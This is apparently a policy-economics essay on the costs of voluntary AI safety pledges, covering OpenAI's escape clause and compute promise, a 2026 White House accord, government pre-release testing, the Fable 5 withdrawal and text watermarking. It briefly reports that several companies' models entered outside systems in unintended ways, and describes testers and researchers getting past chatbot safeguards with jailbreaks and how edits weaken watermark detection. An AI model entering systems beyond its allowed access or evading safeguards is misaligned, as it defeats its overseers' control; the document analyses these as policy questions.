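OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on competitors, but from the opposite starting point. Its *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. An April 2025 revision said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

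Anthropic's conditional commitments take effect when rivals behave well, while OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its own duty when one rival behaves badly. OpenAI must announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it decides for itself whether each condition holds.

An escape clause can reduce a pledge's effective cost by much more than the probability of its use suggests. Suppose a company would always keep its promise, and a safety delay costs $20 million in ordinary times but $300 million when a rival is launching a competing model. If rivals are launching 10 percent of the time, the expected cost is $18 million from ordinary times plus $30 million from rival launches, or $48 million in total. A clause that lifts the requirement whenever a rival is launching applies only 10 percent of the time but removes more than 60 percent of the expected cost.

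### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump has no dramatic promise like the one to halt. Its title refers to "super intelligence", but as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explained, this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The terms take up a single page and consist of "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino lists them as follows:

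1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
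4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no trigger, so it applies from the start and in every situation. Even its modest terms are therefore more likely to affect ordinary work than a promise reserved for an emergency. One term is very demanding if read literally, because it requires a company to ensure that its models never enter outside systems. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done so. If the term requires only controls meant to prevent this, a company can comply even when a model enters an outside system.

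The third layer depends on who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but any reader of the accord can see the gap. Anthropic's requirement of a "disinterested" reviewer would exclude at least the more obvious conflicts.

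Desai proposed minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and commercial ties, and independent checks on the quality of their work. These changes would add only a few lines to the accord, but they could turn an inexpensive review into a long and intrusive one. She also warned that assessments could become too expensive for small developers.

The board committee provision may matter more than its dull wording suggests. Directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they knew nothing, and American company law sometimes lets shareholders sue directors who ignore serious warnings. The accord doesn't create this liability, but if the reports are candid, it may produce the documents shareholders would need to sue.

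The accord is only "morally binding", so there are few other ways to enforce it. According to Duball, when Trump named agencies that could deal with bad actors, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceptive claims. The commission could still treat a broken public promise as deception, but companies have less reason to fear this if the president doesn't mention the agency.

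The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into "laws or regulations". Basu considered this reference vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that left other questions open. The companies accepted deadlines in early December, which filled one gap in the accord. A standard for auditors would probably add more to the cost, because a deadline for an undefined audit is easy to meet.

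### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

If vague wording is the main reason pledges cost little, a pledge with an exact figure should cost more. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute, or computing power, is among the most expensive things an AI company buys.

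The promise specified an amount, a purpose and a period, which is more than most safety pledges do. But OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, or say whether the total included chips it had ordered but not received, so nobody outside the company could work out what 20 percent came to or whether the team was getting it. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could supply very little in the first year and claim that the rest would follow.

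Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Fortune then reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but their accounts are consistent with what Leike wrote under his own name.

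On August 1, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had announced the year before. The purpose was now broader, because safety efforts across a whole company can include work OpenAI would have done anyway, such as filtering harmful requests and testing products before launch. If OpenAI already used 15 percent of its compute for such work, the new version would require only another 5 percent.

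On the other hand, the new version was no longer tied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total. The restated promise could therefore cost more than the original, depending on how fast OpenAI grew and what it counted as safety. Outsiders could not check either version. The exact figure made the nominal cost look easy to calculate, but it did little to make a breach easier to prove.

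### Scoring depth from the text

Trade agreements offer the best case for measuring depth from wording. In *The design of international trade agreements*, Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014) coded 587 agreements on about 100 items each and built two measures of depth. The simpler one gives an agreement one point for removing nearly all tariffs and one each for substantive provisions on services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property, for a maximum of seven. The other uses a statistical model to estimate a single underlying depth from 48 items, so some provisions count more than others.

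The coding rule distinguishes duties from good intentions. A clause that requires a country to treat foreign service companies like its own counts as substantive, while a statement that the parties wish to open their service markets does not. Under the same rule, the Seoul promise "to work toward information sharing" would score no points, and the promise to publish a safety framework by a given summit would score one.

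Dür and colleagues then tested whether the scores were related to trade. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to estimate how trade differed when the countries had an agreement. On average, agreements increased trade, but deep agreements accounted for most of the effect. Provisions on domestic regulation, which go beyond tariffs, also made a difference. A reader of the texts alone could thus have predicted, on average, which agreements would change trade more.

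The provisions may not have caused all the additional trade. The selection effect could explain some of it, because governments may sign deeper agreements with partners whose trade they already expect to grow. The scores also measure how much an agreement covers, which is closer to nominal cost than to depth as Downs and colleagues use the term. For example, an agreement that removes tariffs gets a point even if the tariffs were already close to zero.

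Still, the method works better for trade than it could for AI pledges. Trade negotiators write long texts in similar legal language, so coders can compare hundreds of them. Countries publish their tariffs, which provides much of the missing baseline. Many agreements let one government bring a dispute against another, and an exporter who still has to pay an abolished tariff will notice and complain. A government that expects such complaints has reason to accept only the duties it is prepared to carry out, so its wording is some evidence of its intentions. AI companies can accept strict wording with much less fear of being held to it.

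Dür and colleagues tested their scores against trade figures, but AI pledges also lack comparable data. A coder could give each pledge a point for every part it specifies, and OpenAI's compute promise would score well on scope, action and deadline. But without data on what companies did, nobody could tell whether high scores went with large changes. The few available cases are not encouraging, since the compute promise has the most serious reports of nondelivery.

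Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, explained why wording is an unreliable guide across different kinds of agreement. He distinguished an agreement's legal form from its substance (depth) and its structure (monitoring and enforcement). He called legally binding agreements contracts and nonbinding ones pledges. A pledge can be deeper than a contract, so legal form does not reveal how much an agreement changes.

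Negotiators also trade these features against one another. Raustiala argued that governments which accept a binding form may protect themselves by weakening the substance or the monitoring. They can promise more when the agreement isn't binding. Strict wording is therefore stronger evidence of depth in an enforceable contract than in a pledge, where the signatory may have accepted it because nobody could enforce it. The Seoul promise to halt a model and the audit terms of the Joint Commitment are both pledges in Raustiala's sense, so legal form can't explain why the first is stricter. The difference in structure might explain it. A company alone decides when the Seoul duty to halt arises, whereas under the Joint Commitment an outside auditor is supposed to inspect the company's controls whether or not the company has found anything wrong.

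## Giving governments access to models before release

Pledges of pre-deployment access ask a company to hand over a model for a government body to test before release, and to answer questions. None of the published pledges requires the company to wait for approval, but a government can act on what it finds, while an outside auditor can only report it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that officials had already helped to test, and OpenAI delayed the general release of another at the government's request. If access caused these interruptions, they are the best evidence so far of what it can cost.

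### What a government receives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this testing in the United States. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, UK AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers.

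Evaluators learn most from a version of the model that the public never gets. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A finished product may refuse to help attack a power station, which leaves evaluators unsure whether it could have helped. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them. Evaluators also need the finished product to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past. Even with both versions, they lack an insider's knowledge, since UK AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their models.

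An executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of access before release, while NIST's announcement doesn't specify a period and also covers testing after release. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, some of them in classified settings, and they share their findings in a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

The findings go to the developer first. UK AISI's testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and passed the results to the company so that it could fix the problem. The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies. Keeping results private lets a company give access with less risk of embarrassment. It also makes it hard to judge how much the pledge changes what a company does, since outsiders can't see whether it changed anything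 after a test.

### What access costs a company

The most predictable cost is staff time. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, the company sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Computing power also costs money, but developers already spend a good deal on testing. In its own tests, OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time attacking GPT-5.6. If an hour costs $3, that is $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

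Delay, as in the invented preview pledge, costs sales only once the model is ready to launch.

Leaks are less likely but could be worse. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results, and that federal systems holding these details could attract attackers. A stolen copy of a model without safeguards would be more dangerous than the version on sale.

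Access also gives a government leverage. Officials who have seen a model early know what it can do and when the company plans to launch it, so they can ask for changes when refusing is most awkward. CAISI has added leverage because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. Companies will find it harder to budget for what officials may ask of them later than for engineers and processor time.

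### From promise to practice, 2023 to May 2026

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He founded Britain's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November.

Ten months after the first announcement, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute access to test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March 2024 and hadn't yet allowed such testing either. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's main relationship was with the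 American institute.

Clegg's objection is partly about cost. If ten governments each want two weeks of engineers' time, the same mild promise costs ten times as much, unless the governments share their results. But his objection doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had not given access to the one government they had promised it to.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a promise. It was not among the companies Sunak had named in June, so the charge against it rests on what the parties agreed at Bletchley. The published summary of that agreement supported testing before release but didn't plainly commit companies to submit their future models to the British institute. One sceptic suspected that the drafters had worded it to avoid binding companies. The dispute shows how little the early promises constrained anyone, since "priority access" could mean access before the public, before other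 researchers, or merely ahead of a queue.

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. These terms are firmer than the British formula because they specify when access begins. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover the other leading developers.

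The arrangement survived a change of government. On its first day, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that made companies submit safety tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers expected the renamed institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI. The institute kept testing, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms.

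Forty evaluations are good evidence that companies complied, but weaker evidence that the agreements changed what they did, because a company that wants to sell to the government, or to know about flaws before its customers do, already has reasons to accept free testing. A developer has little commercial reason to give anybody unreleased models without safeguards, so this part of the practice probably goes beyond what companies would have done without the agreements.

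By then, Britain was also getting access in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos changed what the US government wanted from access. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

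The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the order doesn't define. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

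The order's 30-day period runs before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, noted the difference in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The order sets no limit on the time between release to those partners and release to everyone else, so a company that follows it could wait much longer than a month before selling its model widely. Heath also recounted reports that officials had first planned a 90-day period and cut it to 30 to satisfy the industry. If those reports are right, the companies bargained over the period before partner release but left the wait between partner and public release without a limit.

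To address fears of licensing, Section 3(c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Section 5(a) preserves all powers that agencies already have under other laws.

### Two interrupted launches

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations, for defending their own software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of dangerous request.

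Then researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and a day of hurried talks followed. On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

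Officials and Anthropic disagree about what came before. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 13 David Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" the problem. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter gave no details.

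Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

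OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an "open access launch" for that day.

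CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, which was 13 days later than planned. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government as giving a green light. A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted."

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the voluntary framework was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

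Conner, who follows technology policy at the Center for American Progress, said outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether participating companies may still share models with other governments. The last point matters to Britain because an American company gave UK AISI early access to Mythos voluntarily, and a clause in the framework, which the institute may never have read, could end such access.

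Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot judge its cost from its wording. A company that says it follows the framework may be doing a great deal or very little. Even the signatories may not know what a launch will require if the document leaves that decision to officials, as the order did.

### The government's case for acting

The officials who acted in June had serious reasons. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have that ability too. That spring, UK AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours or so a skilled human hacker would need.

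Lutnick and Bessent also had to decide before anyone knew how far the Amazon technique reached. A narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broad one. Pausing the model would cost Anthropic some weeks of sales even if the danger turned out to be small, but if it turned out to be large, waiting could let attackers do damage that no later order would undo. The official who spoke to Axios said the pause would give the government time to strengthen its own defenses. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) also mentions a report that officials suspected Chinese laboratories of training their own models on Claude's output. Fear of jailbreaks alone does not explain why the controls applied to foreigners, but this suspicion would.

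Anthropic's tests later weakened the case. Every other model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. It also reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts thought better of Fable 5 than the directive implied, and consulting them first might have prevented the shutdown.

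Even critics of the process grant that a government may need such a power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the action "may have been legitimate", and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. Rasser objects that officials had no standard way to check Amazon's claim and no milder remedy than export controls.

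### What the interruptions cost

Anthropic's published figures don't break sales down by model, so only a range is possible. The company's stock market filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of $90 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That average is too low for June because revenue was growing fast, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Traders Union's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5* puts the company's annual rate in May at $47 billion, or about $129 million a day.

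Over the 18 days of the withdrawal, that rate would bring in $2.3 billion. The loss must have been far smaller, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The size of the loss depends on what share of revenue the two withdrawn models would have earned, and on what their users did instead. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (the fragments of text AI companies bill for) for the new models and $25 for its Opus models. A customer who switched to Opus and used it the same amount would still have paid half as much. The shares in the table are assumptions.

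| Share of revenue from the withdrawn models | Loss if their users bought nothing | Loss if they all switched to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $46 million | $23 million |
| 10% | $232 million | $116 million |
| 25% | $580 million | $290 million |

The figures in the lower rows of the table are probably too high because the models had been on sale for only three days. Many users also pay by the month and would not have canceled within 18 days, and Anthropic could use the idle processors for other work. But the table leaves out customers who left for good, the engineers' work on the new classifier, and the harmless requests it now blocks. The hypothetical preview pledge put the cost of a hold at $15 million a day, which corresponds to a share of nearly 12 percent. That figure is plausible, but it may be high.

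On June 18, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the shutdown's longer-term damage to Anthropic. Its median forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88 percent to 78 percent. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast. Investors still learned that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice, and this could recur with every model release.

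OpenAI's delay was milder, since approved customers had GPT-5.6 throughout and everyone else could use its older models. The delay lasted thirteen days, or 3.6 percent of a year. If the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent, and nobody made up for the wait by buying more later, the delay cost about 0.36 percent of a year's revenue. The timing may have mattered more than the length. Fable 5 was still off the market on June 26, so launching then as planned would have given OpenAI five days without its strongest rival. Instead, GPT-5.6 reached the public eight days after Fable 5 returned.

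### Whether the access pledges caused these costs

Only losses that the pledges made more likely count toward their cost, and Anthropic's withdrawal is only weakly connected to the pledges. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which applies whether or not a company lets officials test its models. The framework under the June order didn't exist yet. The warning came from Amazon, not from a government evaluation, and concerned a model that anyone could buy. The same report could have reached officials on the same day even if Anthropic had never shown the government anything.

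Anthropic had publicly announced the abilities of Mythos in April, so those officials could have learned to fear the model without several weeks of close work with the company. Another possible explanation is political and unrelated to access. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. During the shutdown Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that "every passing day" proved it had been right to drop Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Rasser thinks an objective observer could see personal animosity at work, though his argument for a better process does not depend on it.

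Pre-release access may have shortened the shutdown, because CAISI already knew the model and could check the new classifier within days. On June 18, FutureSearch forecast that Fable 5 would return around July 22, three weeks later than it did. One forecast is weak evidence, but if a working relationship with the testers shortened the shutdown by even a week, the access pledge had a negative effective cost in this episode.

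The connection is closer in OpenAI's case. The company gave the government a preview, which it described as part of its "ongoing engagement", and officials asked it to limit the launch because of what they saw. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Without the preview, they might have learned of these abilities only after the launch, or from OpenAI's announcement a few days before it.

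Without a preview, officials might also have reacted more harshly, as they had to Fable 5. The expected cost of the pledge depends on how likely they were to restrict the model with and without a preview, and nobody knows either probability. Suppose the chance was 90 percent with a preview and 60 percent without one. If a restriction costs $100 million in both cases, the preview adds $30 million to the expected cost of the pledge. If the restriction without a preview would have been a complete shutdown costing $200 million, the preview saves the company $30 million on average.

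It is also hard to separate what OpenAI gave up from what it would have done anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had planned two more weeks of testing by its own staff. Some of that testing might have delayed features or customers' access regardless. Altman's remark about the planned open launch suggests otherwise, but he had a reason to blame the government for the wait.

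The export controls also influenced the pledges. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, new teams for shared research and a "significant compute allocation". Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier work, and some was new. These commitments will cost money every year. The June shutdown is the most likely reason Anthropic offered so much at once.

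The shutdown showed OpenAI what refusing a request could lead to, which raises the breach cost in the formula even though the wording of the agreements didn't change. The Center for American Progress regards the shutdown as an implicit threat to every later model. It probably explains only part of OpenAI's consent, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before June 12.

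### How early readings of the order fared

Between June 2 and June 12, people could judge the order only by its text and what they knew of the administration. Their interpretations are therefore a small test of whether anyone could have foreseen the cost of access.

Giving governments access was voluntary in the narrow sense that companies could decide for themselves whether to take part and when to launch. No law made Anthropic ask permission before it released Fable 5 on June 9, and OpenAI could have declined to limit GPT-5.6. But Anthropic lost its best models for 18 days, whereas anyone who took "voluntary" literally would have expected a company that ignored officials' wishes to suffer nothing worse than bad relations.

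Heath, writing in Just Security before the export controls, also accepted that the order created no licensing system. He argued that the administration could not lawfully create one without a new act of Congress or an existing statute, and that the scheme depended on the industry's cooperation. He contrasted the order with export controls, which carry legal penalties. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, under an existing statute, against a company that officials said had declined to cooperate.

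Heath expected courts to stop any licensing scheme that lacked a plausible legal basis. Courts had little chance to do this with the export controls, because the Commerce Department lifted them a week after an Anthropic customer sued on June 23. Whether the 2018 act applies remains unsettled, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software.

He was more accurate about the trusted partners. While most commentators discussed the 30 days, he warned that officials and developers might keep a strong model within a group of approved users. Three weeks later, GPT-5.6 launched to such a group, though the restriction lasted 13 days rather than indefinitely. His suggestion that large companies would gain from the arrangement looks weaker, at least for Anthropic.

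The boldest forecast came from an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group. The group's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) recalls the author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that it set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and says the analysis was correct. Events fit that analysis better than a literal reading of the order. Conner's organization, *Transformer* and a fellow at the Wharton business school all came to speak of licensing in some form.

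The forecast was less accurate about the cause. Fable 5 came off the market because of a Commerce Department export-control directive, not the order, and the department could have issued that directive even if Trump had never signed the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The word "licensing" also suggests rules that an applicant can meet, but the same author complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a strong model approved.

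The order's text did contain a hint, because section 3(c) withholds permission for licensing only under that section, and section 5(a) preserves every other power. The White House official who cited the order in July as proof that companies decide for themselves was claiming more than it provides. But presidents put a clause like section 5(a) into almost every executive order. Hundreds of those orders led to nothing similar, so a reader in June 2026 had little reason to take the clause as a warning.

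## Watermarking AI-generated content

The promise to mark AI-generated content gives officials no say over a launch, so it can't cause an interruption like the one Anthropic and OpenAI went through in June 2026. A company that marks its output pays for engineering and computing. The quality of its output may fall somewhat, and it may lose customers who don't want others to know they used AI. For text, the loss of customers could be the largest of these costs, and it depends on what competitors do.

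### What the companies promised

The White House fact sheet of July 2023 mentions mechanisms to ensure that users know when "content" is AI-generated, which would include text. The full commitment, which Google quoted in January 2025 in correspondence with the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, is narrower. It says companies will help users understand "if audio or visual content is AI-generated", through watermarking, robust provenance (a record of where a file came from) or both. Anthropic's Claude produced only text in 2023, so the company could sign this commitment without producing any content that it covered.

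*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment into four parts to score the signatories: robust marks for audio, robust marks for visual content, a tool for checking whether content came from the company's own systems, and work with the industry on a common technical framework. The checking tool adds to the cost of the commitment because a mark that nobody outside the company can read won't bother many customers.

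### Marks in files, images and sound

The cheapest mark is metadata, a note attached to the file, because writing and signing a few lines takes almost no computing power. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a metadata standard that includes a cryptographic signature, so that others can verify who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), signed metadata produces no false positives, since nobody's own work carries OpenAI's signature by accident. But metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it.

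A hidden signal is harder to lose because it is part of the image or sound itself. The generator changes pixels or sound waves too slightly for people to notice, and a matching program detects the pattern. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes several versions for images. The simplest alters individual pixels. A sturdier one hides information in the mathematical form that image compression uses, which takes more computing. Another plants a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts, which also takes a lot of computing. Outsiders need the matching program to find any of these signals, and companies don't always release it. Meta, for example, said it put invisible watermarks in its images but did not share the model that detects them.

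### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no pixels to alter, and anyone who copies it leaves the metadata behind. The mark therefore has to lie in the choice of words. The best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, and the method intervenes just before each choice:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
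2. A program converts the preceding token into a number and uses it to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share g of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
4. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
5. The model turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The bonus changes the model's choice only where several tokens are plausible. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so likely that the model will choose it even if it is on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a stricter version that forbids red tokens, but it could stop the model from writing the name.

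Anyone who knows how the program seeds the generator can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use about gT green tokens in a text of T tokens. If the text contains G of them, the test statistic is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The z-score measures the excess of green tokens in standard deviations. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. The expected number is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The excess of 30 gives a z of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, so their detector would flag this text. At that threshold, the theoretical false alarm rate is about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

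In their own test, 200-token passages from a small model contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorized text. Code poses the same difficulty, since a standard line has few alternatives.

Each edit to a watermarked passage can affect two tokens, because the replacement token has a random color and also changes the list for the token after it. If somebody replaces 50 scattered tokens out of 200, about 100 tokens return to even odds of being green. An average passage would then have about 80 green tokens among the 100 unaffected and 50 among the 100 affected. The total of 130 is the same as in the worked example, and only just enough for detection. A passage that started with 130 green tokens would fall to about 115, with a z of 2.1, and go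 undetected.

The false-alarm rate is also less certain than the formula implies, because real writing isn't as random as coin tosses. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that the z values of unmarked text did not follow the expected distribution, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reported more false positives than the theory allows. Repeated phrases are one cause. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 30 times collects 30 green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested counting each repeated pair only once.

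False alarms that affect customers can become a cost to the company. If a university checks 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 means about three false accusations, while a rate of 1 percent means about a thousand.

### Google's test on live users

Google was the first to put a text watermark into a large commercial chatbot, and it measured the effect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes its method, SynthID-Text. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, without adding a bonus to any token, and enters them in a knockout tournament. Random scores derived from a secret key decide each match, and the tournament's winner becomes the next token. With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random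 scores, so the watermark need not make the writing worse.

To check this in practice, Google sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to the ordinary one. It then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Both differences favored the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no preference.

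The computing cost was small too. On a small Google model, the watermark raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57 percent, and the percentage would be lower for a larger model. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models and that expense rises in proportion to the time per token, the watermark adds at most $5.7 million a year.

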